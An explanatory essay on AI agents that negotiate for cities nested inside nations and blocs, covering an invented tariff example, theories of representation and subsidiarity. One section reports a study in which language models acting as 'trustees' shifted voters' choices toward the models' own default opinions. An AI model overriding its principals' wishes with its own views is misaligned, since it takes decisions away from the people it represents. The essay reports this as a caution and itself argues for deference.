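# AI agents that negotiate for a city inside a nation inside a bloc

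## What it means to negotiate for a collective inside other collectives

An AI negotiating agent is a software system that exchanges offers and settles terms with other parties on someone else's behalf. It may represent a shopper, a company, or a collective, which is a group that can hold a position and send a representative. Many collectives sit inside larger ones. A city belongs to a nation, and the nation may belong to a bloc such as the European Union. The city's agent then represents people whom higher-level agents also represent in the same deal.

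In an invented example, nations A, B and C form a bloc that charges one common tariff on goods from outside. Each nation has three cities of equal population, named A1, A2 and A3 in nation A and likewise in B and C. The bloc is negotiating with an outside country, D, over a cut in the tariff on D's machine parts from 10 to 5 per cent. City A1, nation A, the bloc and D each have a delegate. A1 is a port whose factories buy imported parts, and the cut would bring it 6 million a year. A2 makes machine parts and would lose 2 million. A3 supplies A2's factories and would lose 1 million. Nation A as a whole would gain 3 million, although two of its three cities would lose.

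One question is whose preferences count, and how. Nation A's delegate could support the cut because the total is positive, or oppose it because most of the nation's people live in cities that lose. A separate question is which instruction prevails if A2's council tells its delegate to fight the cut while nation A's government tells its own delegate to sign. Nearly everything else in the subject is part of one of these two questions.

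### The basic terms

A principal is the person or collective an agent acts for. The delegate is the agent, human or AI, that negotiates. A mandate is the set of instructions and limits the principal gives the delegate. A1's council might tell its delegate to aim for a tariff of 5 per cent, accept anything up to 7, and ask permission before promising money to another city. Shoppers are about to write simple mandates too. Walmart's planned Agent Gateway will let them set spending limits for an AI assistant, approve its orders and revoke its access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026).

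The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. In the example, the tariff stays at 10 per cent and everyone carries on as before, so each city's gain at the disagreement point is zero.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. If *u*(*x*) is the utility of a deal *x* and *u*(*d*) is the utility of the disagreement point *d*, the principal's gain from the deal is *u*(*x*) − *u*(*d*). A principal who cares only about its own result should refuse any deal for which this gain is negative. Because negotiators seldom know how things will turn out, theorists usually scale the numbers so that they also rank gambles by their average utility. For example, a principal with utilities of 0, 3 and 6 for three outcomes is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a coin flip between the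 other two. This definition does not make one principal's unit of utility equal to another's. The three cities' figures in the example can be added only because the example treats utility as money.

A human diplomat can rely mostly on an intuitive sense of what people at home would accept. With an AI delegate, somebody has to write down their preferences or let the system infer them, and any mistake about those preferences affects every offer the delegate makes.

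### What nesting adds

A lawyer with one client has to find out what the client wants and then pursue it. Nesting complicates this, first because the same person belongs to several principals at once. A worker in one of A2's machine-parts factories, for example, is a resident of A2, a citizen of nation A and a member of the bloc's public, so three delegates act for her. If nation A's government looks only at the total, one delegate argues against the tariff cut and another argues for it, both on her behalf.

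Overlap also leads to double counting. Suppose a mediator measures support for the cut by adding the gains of all the principals with delegates in the room, and gets 9 from 6 for A1 and 3 for nation A. The sum is meaningless because nation A's 3 already includes A1's 6, so A1's residents are counted twice and those of A2 and A3 only once.

A deal also binds levels that did not sign it. Once the bloc agrees to 5 per cent, customs officers in every port charge 5 per cent, and A2 cannot keep the old rate. The European Union's AI Act has this structure, with rules made by the bloc and enforced by national governments. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023) noted that cities and regions had a largely consultative role in drafting those rules. A deal can affect higher levels too, though usually more weakly. If A1 grants D's shipping line a long lease on its docks, nation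 A can no longer offer those docks as a concession in a later negotiation.

This matters mainly because cities, nations and blocs want different things on some subjects. Wright (2026), in *Some 95% of new city climate targets set in the last decade*, reported that 58 per cent of the signatories of the Global Covenant of Mayors, an alliance of local governments on climate and energy, had set more ambitious emissions targets than their national governments. Cities choose whether to join, and keen ones are presumably more likely to, so the figure is a poor guide to cities in general. Still, it shows that a resident can easily live under two official targets for the same emissions, one from the city and one from the nation.

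### Three ways to arrange the delegates

Under the simplest arrangement, one agent serves every level. The cities, the nations and the bloc all tell it what they want, and it looks for a deal with D that suits them as well as possible. Having everyone's information helps it find bargains. If a deal gains A1 6 million but costs A2 and A3 3 million between them, the agent could propose that A1 pay 2.5 million to A2 and 1.5 million to A3. A1 would then be 2 million ahead and the other two half a million each. But the agent also has the information that A1 could afford more and that A2 would settle for less. A2's council, like a house buyer who shares a lawyer with the seller, has no delegate of its own to hold out for a better split, so it has to trust the agent's idea of a fair one.

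In a chain, each level has its own agent. The delegates of A1, A2 and A3 work out a position for nation A, the delegates of A, B and C work out a position for the bloc, and the bloc's delegate takes that position to D. This needs thirteen delegates, not counting D's, and five negotiations: one inside each nation, one inside the bloc and one with D. Every council has its own agent and lines of responsibility are clear, but information can be lost between levels. If nation A's delegate reports to the bloc only that A is in favour, the bloc's delegate will negotiate with D without knowing about A2's loss or that a modest payment would have covered it.

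A city can also send its agent abroad while keeping its place in the chain. A1 has no legal power to cut a tariff. Which powers a city ought to have is a question of subsidiarity, the principle that each decision belongs to the lowest level able to handle it adequately. But a port city can still discuss matters such as docking fees or terminal investment with D, and these side talks can alter the main ones. Suppose D offers A1 a port agreement worth 2 million a year, available only if the tariff talks fail. A1's disagreement point rises from 0 to 2 million, and its gain from the tariff cut falls from 6 million to 4 million. The most A1 would pay to win over A2 and A3 falls by the same amount. The surplus for the three cities to share therefore shrinks from 3 million to 1 million, although A2 and A3 took no part in the port talks and may not know about them.

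### City diplomacy as it exists

Cities already deal directly with foreign governments through human delegates. Klaus (2023), in *How Mayors and City Leaders Are Reshaping Foreign Policy*, put the number of organised city associations at between 250 and 300, nearly half of them working across borders. C40, a climate network that eighteen cities founded in 2005, is among the largest. It now has 96 member cities, with about 920 million people and about 23 per cent of the world's economy, based on 2024 data. These figures cover everyone who lives or works in the wider city, which is a larger group than the mayors' electorates. For example, a commuter from beyond the city limits is counted but may not be able to vote for the mayor.

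The Urban 20, or U20, brings city demands to the G20, the forum of the largest economies. The mayors of Buenos Aires and Paris launched it in 2017, and it is convened by C40 and United Cities and Local Governments, a world association of municipalities. Urban 20 says its cities have over 500 million people. C40's *Driving city priorities forward in global negotiations* describes a procedure that resembles a small chain of delegation. One or two cities from the country holding the G20 presidency chair the work. More than thirty cities agree on shared priorities and draft a communiqué, which they hand to that country's government before the national leaders meet.

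New York and Los Angeles chaired Urban 20 in 2026. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani Welcomes Mayors from Around the World to New York City* (2026), expected 25 mayors, along with deputies and senior officials, from 34 cities at the summit of 19 to 21 September. The mayors were scheduled to ratify the communiqué on the Sunday, and representatives of national governments and the United Nations would then respond. Urban 20's *2026*, the group's record of the year, dates the communiqué to 18 September, the day before the summit opened, so the cities had probably settled the text before their mayors met. The communiqué's priorities were housing, climate and migration. The host cities openly disagreed on migration with their own national government, which was due to receive the communiqué as G20 host. In the announcement of the summit, Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, spoke of immigrant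 communities facing "attacks from the federal government".

The U20 can recommend but cannot bind anyone. Cities have recently gained more formal roles of this kind. In June 2026 mayors from the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, adopted a declaration at their first summit since the G7 recognised cities as an official engagement group. They want to help shape the G7's priorities as well as carry them out, according to City Diplomacy Lab's *The Nancy Declaration* (2026). London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was due to address world leaders in November at the COP31 climate summit in Türkiye, according to C40's *Sadiq Khan warns world leaders at COP31* (2026). C40's cities attend these conferences as observers. A delegate for A1 with comparable standing could lobby D and embarrass nation A, but it could not sign the tariff deal or stop it.

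A separate seat also doesn't free a city from its nation's quarrels. Klaus found that in 2022 and 2023 national disagreements, including over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, had quietly entered negotiations that cities were supposedly leading. A foreign government dealing with A1's delegate would therefore have reason to ask whether the delegate's position is really the city's.

### What AI delegates do in late 2026

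Businesses already use AI agents to negotiate. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals on a large scale, while the companies deploying them are still working out how much authority the agents should have. A consumer's agent can fill a grocery cart and pay for it, but the retailer decides whether to let the agent in, according to *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment, employees in one office had AI agents represent both buyers and sellers in a week-long marketplace. In each case, the agent represents an identifiable customer or company, and no larger collective has its own agent negotiating over the same purchase.

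Agents that negotiate for communities and public bodies are mainly proposals. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines a personal agent for everyone. Krier argues that such agents would make bargaining so easy that ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. In a smaller version, homeowners facing a developer each privately enter the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one offer. Krier expects honest entries because everyone receives the same price and an inflated demand may prevent a deal. That reasoning is weaker for the homeowner with the highest minimum. If all must consent, that person's entry sets the price, so raising it slightly may increase the payment. Krier would settle some questions,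 such as the character of a neighbourhood, outside the market, by giving each person an equal vote regardless of wealth.

Krier's coalition is formed from below by people whose agents already have their preferences. Eduardo Albrecht, of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, starts with groups that have no agents. In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, Albrecht (2025) proposes AI proxies for people whom international bodies seldom hear. Albrecht is testing two, "Amina" and "Abdalla", which use a curated body of knowledge to answer questions as a refugee or a combatant from the Sudan–Chad border region might. Albrecht wants such proxies to add to human participation without replacing it, and wants the communities concerned to be able to opt out. These conditions matter because such a proxy is not yet a delegate in the sense defined above. It may represent refugees' views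 fairly, but it has no mandate from them until refugees themselves can instruct, correct and dismiss it.

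## Whose interests the agent should count

Nation A's gain of 3 million from the tariff cut is a net figure, and anyone who decides by it takes a side in a long dispute among political philosophers. They let A1's larger gain outweigh A2's loss, regardless of A2 being a city with its own council, and they count no one outside nation A.

### Only persons count

Individualists hold that things can go well or badly only for someone with a life to lead. A city has no life apart from its residents' lives, so whatever is good for the city must be good for some of them. If every person also matters equally, wherever they live, an agent should count collectives only for their effects on people. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge defended theories of international justice along these lines. An agent built on these theories could still protect A2's council, because people need councils to run their schools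 and drains, but it would do so for the residents' sake.

Maximizing the total of individual interests can conflict with a collective's right to govern itself. Suppose merging A2 into A1 would save 4 million a year, and A2's residents value their separate council at 3 million. The merger increases the total, so by this standard it should go ahead over their objections. An individualist can correctly reply that the total already includes the value A2's residents place on governing themselves. But a right to self-government ought to hold even when somebody else would gain more by overriding it.

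Individualists can accept rights of that kind for persons, such as the right to vote, but a right for the city is harder to justify. Preda argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that interests which members merely share support only rights that they hold individually. A right held by the city itself would require a collective interest that does not reduce to its members' interests, and individualists deny that such interests exist.

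### Collectives with claims of their own

Others accept that collectives have claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* distinguishes those who give a group moral standing like a person's from those who treat its rights as held jointly by its members. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), imagined representatives of peoples choosing rules to govern relations between them without knowing how large or rich their own people was. For Rawls, a people has a reasonably just government, a feeling of belonging together and a moral character, so it can offer fair terms and keep to them. Its interests include its territory, institutions and self-respect as well as its income.

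Rawls concluded that peoples should treat one another as free and equal. He thought rich peoples should help poor ones until the poor ones can sustain decent institutions, but owe them no further transfers to even out incomes. He imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the other's benefit.

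Rawls was writing about peoples with their own governments, and A2 is only a city. But A2 can pass the test in Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which counts a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. Such a group can hold a position that none of its members holds. For example, if three councillors each back a different pair out of three projects, every project passes by two votes to one, and the council is committed to all three even though no councillor supported that programme.

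As Briggs (2012) recounts in *The normative standing of group agents*, List and Pettit infer that the law should grant group agents rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than persons have. They remain individualists about value, since they think these rights should exist for the good of people. Their work therefore supports the claim that A2 can take a position and keep a promise, which any negotiating partner needs to know. It does not show that harm to A2 is anything more than harm to its residents.

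Writers on demoicracy, which means several peoples governing together without becoming one people, try to count both persons and peoples. Kalypso Nicolaïdis developed the idea for the European Union. Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig proposed giving citizens and member peoples equal standing in making common law. Under a rule like theirs, the tariff cut would need the support of both the bloc's residents and its nations. Richard Bellamy relies more on national parliaments. In his account, governments bargain as equals and each answers to its own people, so that no people dominates another.

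Giving collectives equal standing gives people unequal standing when the collectives differ in size. If nation C had a tenth of nation A's population, each resident of C would count as much as ten residents of A. A collective can also invoke self-government to stop outsiders from helping a minority that it mistreats. Rawls answered that a people that violates basic human rights loses its claim to be left alone. On size, a demoicrat can answer that persons are counted alongside peoples. But if a measure must pass both counts and passes only one, the old tariff stays. That suits A2, which loses nothing if the talks fail, but A1 loses 6 million a year.

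### Everyone the deal affects

Suppose a fishing town in another country, E, lies beside the shipping lane to A1. More ships would reduce its catch, but the town belongs to neither the bloc nor D and has no delegate in the talks. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's legal code and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The motive, as Warren (2017) puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, is that people with no say in decisions that significantly affect them are likely to live under forces they can barely control.

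In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle a very demanding form. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who takes part. If the fishing town took part and persuaded the bloc to keep its tariff, the town would be unaffected and so lose its right to a seat. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom the decision might affect. A large economy's decisions could affect nearly anyone, and Goodin accepted that people all over the world should have a vote, through representatives.

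Most people find this absurd. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) argues that voting together with neighbours made sense because dealings with them were frequent, wide-ranging, deep and hard to avoid, not because they lived nearby. Globalisation has created similar dealings over long distances. A1's dockers, for example, may depend more on exporters in D than on anybody in B3. Where only some of a state's laws affect distant people in this way, Goodin sees a case for letting them vote on those laws alone.

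But being affected by a decision is often no reason to have a say in it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, recalls Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may suffer badly from someone's choice of whom to marry but have no right to take part in it. Similarly, job candidates have no say in an appointment, though they have more at stake than anyone on the committee. Defenders of the principle that those affected should have a say reply that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. Valentini answers that a university department could still reasonably leave the choice to all its staff, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts. The purposes of a university can explain why all three are acceptable, but the principle cannot easily do so.

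*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between decision-making units. It also leaves open whether those with more at stake should have heavier votes, a question Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*.

A weaker claim survives these objections and is more useful to an agent. Valentini finds it plausible that decision-makers should usually consider the interests of affected people, even if those people get no vote. Fung and Gray likewise count a duty to review a decision's effects as a modest form of influence. A1's delegate can estimate the fishing town's lost catch and show the council the figure before A1 commits. It cannot take instructions from the town, because it would then serve two principals with opposed aims.

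### How partial a city's delegate may be

The designers of A1's delegate might tell it to promote the welfare of the city, the nation and the bloc together. If the delegate adds the three totals, it counts A1's residents three times, A2's twice and B1's once. If it adds the three averages instead, it divides each total by the population it covers. With *n* people in each city, a resident of A1 then has a weight of 1/*n* in the city's average, 1/(3*n*) in the nation's and 1/(9*n*) in the bloc's. The table leaves out the common factor 1/*n*.

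| Resident of | Adding totals | Adding averages |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 13/9 |
| A2 or A3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 |
| B1, or any other city in B or C | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 1/9 = 1/9 |

The weights are 3:2:1 for totals and 13:4:1 for averages. Let *X* be the combined gain, in millions, of the six cities in B and C from the tariff cut. A delegate that counted everyone once would score the cut at 6 − 2 − 1 + *X* = 3 + *X*, and would support it unless B and C together lost more than 3 million. With totals, A1's delegate scores it at 3 × 6 − 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 + *X* = 12 + *X*, and would support it unless they lost more than 12 million. With averages, multiplied by nine to clear the fractions, the score is 13 × 6 − 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 + *X* = 66 + *X*, so the delegate would support the cut unless they lost more than 66 million.

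Neither adding totals nor adding averages measures the common good well. For A2's delegate, adding totals gives −3 × 2 + 2 × 6 − 2 × 1 + *X* = 4 + *X*, and adding averages gives −13 × 2 + 4 × 6 − 4 × 1 + *X* = −6 + *X*. If B and C break even, the delegate supports the cut under the first formula and opposes it under the second. The weights also depend on the number of layers of government. If nation A grouped A1 and A2 into a province, adding totals would give residents of A1, A2, A3 and B1 weights of 4:3:2:1, although nothing in their lives had changed.

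A delegate might still be right to favour A1 because of its job. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent dealing with outsiders must stay loyal to the principal it represents, and that developers have mostly built agents for the simpler setting where there is only a user to help. Loyalty doesn't reduce fairness if every city has a loyal delegate. If all nine delegates add totals, each resident gets a weight of 3 from their own city's delegate, 2 from each of the other two in their nation and 1 from each of the other six, which makes 13 for everybody. If the delegates add averages instead, everybody gets 13 + 8 + 6 = 27. But if B1 has no delegate, the averages give its residents only 14, while those of B2 and B3 get 23 and everyone in A and C gets 26.

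The delegates also need to be about equally effective. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,000 simulated discussions in which five AI agents, each representing an invented person, divided a budget among four priorities. On average, the final budget overlapped by 75.0 per cent with what a represented person wanted, compared with 68.8 per cent for budgets that other groups wrote on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the overlap by about 6 percentage points. Telling the agent to be as uncooperative as possible, instead of as cooperative as possible, raised it by about another 3. In a companion experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents running on any of four rival models. A city could gain an advantage unrelated to its residents' needs by choosing its model and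 instructions well.

An agent's partiality toward its own city is easiest to defend when the other cities have comparable advocates and someone above them counts every resident once. That partiality also should not affect the figures the agent reports. A1's delegate can argue as hard as it likes for the tariff cut, but the gain it reports to nation A should be 6 million, excluding any share of the nation's or the bloc's gains.

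### Following instructions or using judgement

Political theorists use the word delegate in a narrower sense, for a representative who follows the constituents' instructions. They contrast it with a trustee, who follows their own judgement about what is best. The classic case for trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given after the city elected him to Parliament in 1774. His fellow member for the city had spoken in favour of binding instructions. Burke replied that a representative owes constituents his judgement as well as his hard work. He argued that instructions fix the conclusion before the discussion, and that the people who issue them may be three hundred miles from the arguments.

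Burke told Bristol's voters that their city was part of a nation and the nation part of an empire, and that a member of Parliament had to compare the interests of all three and reconcile them if possible. If Bristol wanted something plainly against the good of the rest, its member should not help it. Burke later acted against his constituents' wishes, including over trade with Ireland. By 1780 he could not have won Bristol again, and he withdrew.

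Burke's argument relies on his view of Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests". A negotiation between the bloc and D is much closer to a congress of ambassadors. His reasoning is stronger inside nation A, when the three cities' delegates meet to work out a national position, but only if the cities see themselves as having a common interest.

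Burke also conflated whose judgement a representative uses with whose good the representative aims at. Later theorists, including Andrew Rehfeld, separated the two. Suppose A2's council orders its representative to block the tariff cut. A delegate in the narrow sense would fight the cut, even though nation A would lose 3 million without it. A trustee for A2 would accept the cut in return for 2.5 million from A1, because that payment would leave A2 half a million ahead. A trustee for the whole nation, which is what Burke wanted to be, would accept the cut even without the payment.

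Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still a common starting point according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, defends a position in between. For Pitkin, representatives act in their constituents' interest and must use judgement, but they should not persistently go against what their constituents want, and they owe an explanation when they differ. A2's delegate would take A1's offer back to the council and explain why it looks better than a fight. Jane Mansbridge pointed out that constituents can also choose a representative who already shares their aims and then leave that person fairly free. This works only if they can tell what the representative's aims are.

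That is difficult with an AI system, and the limited evidence suggests caution about trustees. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the biographies of 100 invented American voters. As delegates in the narrow sense, the models predicted each person's vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored each possible vote from 0 to 100 on how well it would serve that person in the short and long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. When long-term interests dominated the weighting, the trustee votes moved towards the opinions the models gave when asked with no voter in mind. On contested policies, agreement between GPT-4o's votes and its default opinions rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Across the models, agreement rose from 19 to 62 per cent for Republican voters and fell from 92 to 86 per cent for Democrats.

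Trustee votes also moved closer to expert opinion where experts mostly agree, which is the best argument for them. But the models diverged on one of those questions, whether to raise tariffs on most imports. Claude Sonnet opposed the increase for 63 per cent of voters as a delegate and for 99 per cent as a trustee. GPT-4o mini went from 64 per cent opposed to 3 per cent, apparently because its answers changed with the wording. These models are old and the voters were fictional, so the shifts may differ in size in current systems. Still, if A2's council handed its case to such a trustee, its tariff policy could depend on which company's model it had bought. Pitkin's rule is safer. The agent should tell the council when it disagrees and let the council decide. What the agent should do if nation A's government then orders it to give way is a separate problem.

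### Minorities and people without a seat

A council's instructions can also hide conflicting interests within the city. Suppose A1's 6 million consists of a 7 million gain for its factories and a 1 million loss in the neighbourhood beside the docks, where lorry traffic would increase. An individualist simply subtracts that loss from the gain. The loss is more awkward for those who give A1 a claim of its own, because the neighbourhood can demand from A1 the same respect that A1 demands from nation A. A veto for every outvoted neighbourhood would make agreement almost impossible. A milder remedy is to require figures by district in the agent's mandate, so that the council can see who would lose from the deal and compensate them.

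Some people, such as refugees and residents without citizenship, have no council that answers to them. Mansbridge used the term "surrogate representation" for legislators who speak for people outside their districts, but people without a council cannot count on finding such a legislator. AI systems could help them or make matters worse. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes how these systems can omit a group, or erase what is distinctive about it by portraying it in a dominant group's terms. If A1's delegate learned about the city from council minutes, dockside tenants who never attend meetings would be missing from its information. If someone then asked it for the tenants' opinion, it might give the opinion of a typical A1 resident.

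The AI proxies Amina and Abdalla are a deliberate attempt to fill such gaps. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, tested Amina, the simulated refugee, on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in its knowledge base. It correctly answered 16 questions on nutrition, aid and the war in Sudan. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 per cent. Surveys of this kind also reveal little about the trade-offs people would accept, which is what a negotiator most needs to know.

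Albrecht defends the proxy mainly by comparing it with having no proxy. In a war zone or an epidemic, aid agencies may be unable to survey anybody, and an imperfect simulation may be better than no data. Where they can run a survey, the proxy might help them draft it or check answers that look improbable.

Humanitarian workers and mediators raised serious objections when Albrecht presented the proxies at a workshop. One commented that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life" (Albrecht, 2025, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*), and others feared that the proxies would play down real suffering. In a separate study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 participants were more satisfied on average when they joined a discussion with AI agents themselves (7.6 out of 10) than when an agent spoke for them (6.9), though they rated the two about equally fair. Low and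 colleagues (2026) warn in *Habermolt* that agents which misrepresent people could distort a decision while making participation look broad, and that those people might never notice.

Albrecht would use proxies only as a supplement and would also give communities control over them. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur, for example, could approve or modify Amina. That would meet the objection about authority, provided those organisations can actually refuse approval. It would do less to prevent substitution, because once a cheap proxy exists, an agency has less reason to pay for a survey or offer refugees a seat. The proxy then partly causes the lack of other data that justified using it.

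The demand that people speak for themselves cannot apply to those who are unable to. Albrecht quotes researchers at the United Nations University who suggest AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions. Because future generations do not exist yet, nobody can consult them or check a proxy's answers against theirs. For them and for refugees, it would be prudent to let a proxy raise objections but never give consent. A mistaken objection would take some of the negotiators' time, while mistaken consent would let them claim the agreement of people who never gave it.

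## Which level should decide: subsidiarity and the division of powers

An agent can count A2's losses in full even if A2 has no right to decide the tariff. The usual principle for assigning that right is subsidiarity. *Survey Article* (1998), by the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal, defines it as the principle that a higher level should take over a task only if it would be more efficient or effective than the lower level. Follesdal's *Subsidiarity* (2025) treats the lower level's claim as a presumption that good arguments can overturn. A2 therefore keeps control of its buses unless nation A can show that it would run them better.

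### From Emden to the European Union

Johannes Althusius, an early theorist of federalism, had a job much like a city delegate's. From 1604 he was the syndic, or chief legal officer, of Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. As Da Silva recounts in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, Althusius wanted to protect the city from the authorities above it. He described society as associations built from smaller ones, starting with families and guilds, then cities and provinces, and finally the state. In his view, each association exists to meet its members' needs, and a larger one may intrude on a smaller one only where those needs require it.

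This gives the smaller units a great deal of power. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) interprets Althusius as allowing only common projects that every unit prefers to the status quo, so A2 could stop the tariff cut by itself. Althusius also took the existing associations for granted and offered few standards for how they should treat their own members. South Africa's apartheid governments later exploited a version of this tradition to defend the separate "homelands" that the state had created and forced on black South Africans.

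Catholic teaching put more weight on the duty to help (the Latin *subsidium* means "help"). In 1891 Pope Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended families and workers' associations against both state interference and exploitation by employers. Pius XI's *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931) called it unjust for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do. But the state must step in in some cases, such as when a whole class of people is suffering. Smaller bodies have no veto under this version, so A2 could not stop the tariff cut, though nation A would owe support to any workers who lost their jobs.

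The Treaty of Maastricht (1992) made subsidiarity a general principle of European law. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union now sets two conditions for Union action outside its exclusive powers. The member states must be unable to achieve the objective sufficiently, whether through national, regional or local government, and the Union must be able to achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

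Maria Cahill and John Finnis, two of the scholars Da Silva discusses, object that Article 5 uses the old term "subsidiarity" for an efficiency rule. Althusius and the popes were defending groups that had authority of their own, whereas Article 5 divides tasks among governments. The objection is mostly fair, but a pure efficiency rule would give every task to whoever does it best. Article 5 requires the Union to leave a task to the member states if they do it well enough, even if the Union could do it better.

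### Efficiency and self-government

Follesdal gives two reasons for deciding things locally. The first is efficiency, because a city council usually knows its streets and residents better than a ministry does, and a decision with fewer parties takes less time. The second is self-government. People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values and prospects, even if outsiders would run them more competently. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli think this interest supports many of the powers that French speakers have in Quebec.

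The two reasons often favour the same level of government, but not always. Suppose most people in A3 speak a minority language and the city runs its own schools. Nation A's education ministry could run them for a tenth less and get better exam results, because it buys textbooks in bulk and can afford specialist teachers. Efficiency therefore favours the ministry, but A3's residents have a self-government reason to keep control, because they want to decide what their children learn about their own history. The ministry could offer to print textbooks in A3's language, but it would still control later changes to the curriculum. A compromise in which the nation pays for the textbooks and A3 chooses them would recover some of the savings, though probably not all.

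Neither reason automatically outweighs the other. Follesdal judges versions of subsidiarity by what they do for individual people. The versions that give local authorities the most immunity are the least convincing on this view, because they contain no check on how the authorities treat their residents. A3's claim to its schools would be much weaker if the council taught girls less than boys.

### The decentralisation theorem

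The economist Wallace Oates made the efficiency argument for local provision precise in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem concerns a public service that benefits only the residents of the place that provides it. It assumes that a unit of the service costs the same whichever level of government provides it, that each city chooses the best amount for its own residents, and that the central government must provide the same amount everywhere. Under these assumptions, local provision is at least as good as central provision, and it is better if no single amount is best for every city.

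To prove this, let *W*ᵢ(*g*) be city *i*'s net benefit from an amount *g* of the service, and let *g*ᵢ* be the amount that maximizes it. For any uniform amount *g*, *W*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ*) ≥ *W*ᵢ(*g*) in every city, so the total net benefit is at least as large when each city gets its own best amount as when they all get *g*.

Suppose A1 wants 20 evening buses a day and A2 wants 60. Each city loses points equal to the square of the difference between the number of buses it wants and the number it gets, and a point is worth the same in both cities. If both cities must have the same service, the total loss is smallest at 40 buses, where each city loses 20² = 400 points, for a total of 800. If each city decides for itself, neither loses anything.

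The theorem leaves out spillovers, which are effects on people outside the place that makes the decision. Suppose the two cities' timetables don't connect, so passengers who cross the boundary have long waits. Each council ignores the waits that its timetable causes for the other city's residents. A common service of 40 buses would eliminate the waits but lose 800 points in total, so it is better only if each city loses more than 400 points from the waits. If each city loses 300, separate services lose only 600 in total, but if each loses 500, they lose 1,000.

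The threshold depends on how much the cities disagree. If they wanted 35 and 45 buses, each would lose only 25 points under a uniform 40, and fairly minor spillovers would justify it. In general, if each city's preferred number is *k* away from the average, each loses *k*² points under uniformity, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the loss.

But the central government might not have to run 40 buses in each city, as Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate objected in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (2003). Nation A could run 20 buses in A1 and 60 in A2, and also make the timetables connect. If its government was well informed and cared equally about everyone, it could always copy what the cities would have done and then correct for spillovers. Central provision would then never be worse than local provision, so the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on assuming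 uniformity.

Besley and Coate inferred that the case for local decisions has to come from politics. In their model, elected representatives from each district decide on spending in a central legislature, and everyone shares the cost through general taxation. Suppose a bus depot costs 9 million and is worth 7 million to the city that gets it. No city would build one with its own money. In the national assembly, however, the members for A1 and A2 could outvote A3 and approve a depot for each of their cities. The three cities would split the 18 million bill, paying 6 million each. A1 and A2 would each gain 1 million, A3 would lose 6 million, and the nation would lose 4 million overall.

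Central provision still tends to do well in this model when spillovers are large and the districts want similar things, which is close to what Oates thought. But Oates saw uniformity as the main drawback of central government, whereas in this model a rule that every city gets a depot or none does would have protected A3. AI systems might make it much easier for a ministry to learn how many buses each city wants. That would weaken the argument that central governments know too little, but it would not stop a majority from spending a minority's money.

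### Exclusive, shared and reserved powers

Federal constitutions and the EU treaties set out in advance which level of government has the legal power, or competence, to decide a given matter, so governments rarely make this comparison for each new decision. The invented bloc could divide competences much as the EU does.

| Type of competence | Who may act | EU example | Example in the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
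| Exclusive | Only the upper level, unless it authorises the lower one | Customs union, common trade policy | The tariff on machine parts |
| Shared | Both levels, but the lower one only where the upper one has not acted | Environment, transport | Safety standards for machine parts |
| Reserved | Only the lower level | Whatever the treaties do not give the Union | A1's docking fees |

In intermediate cases such as education and culture, the EU may support its members' policies but may not harmonise their laws. Subjects that the EU treaties don't list stay with the member states, whereas in Canada most unlisted subjects go to the federal parliament. Canada's provinces have exclusive power over schools and hospitals, and share power over agriculture and immigration with the federal parliament.

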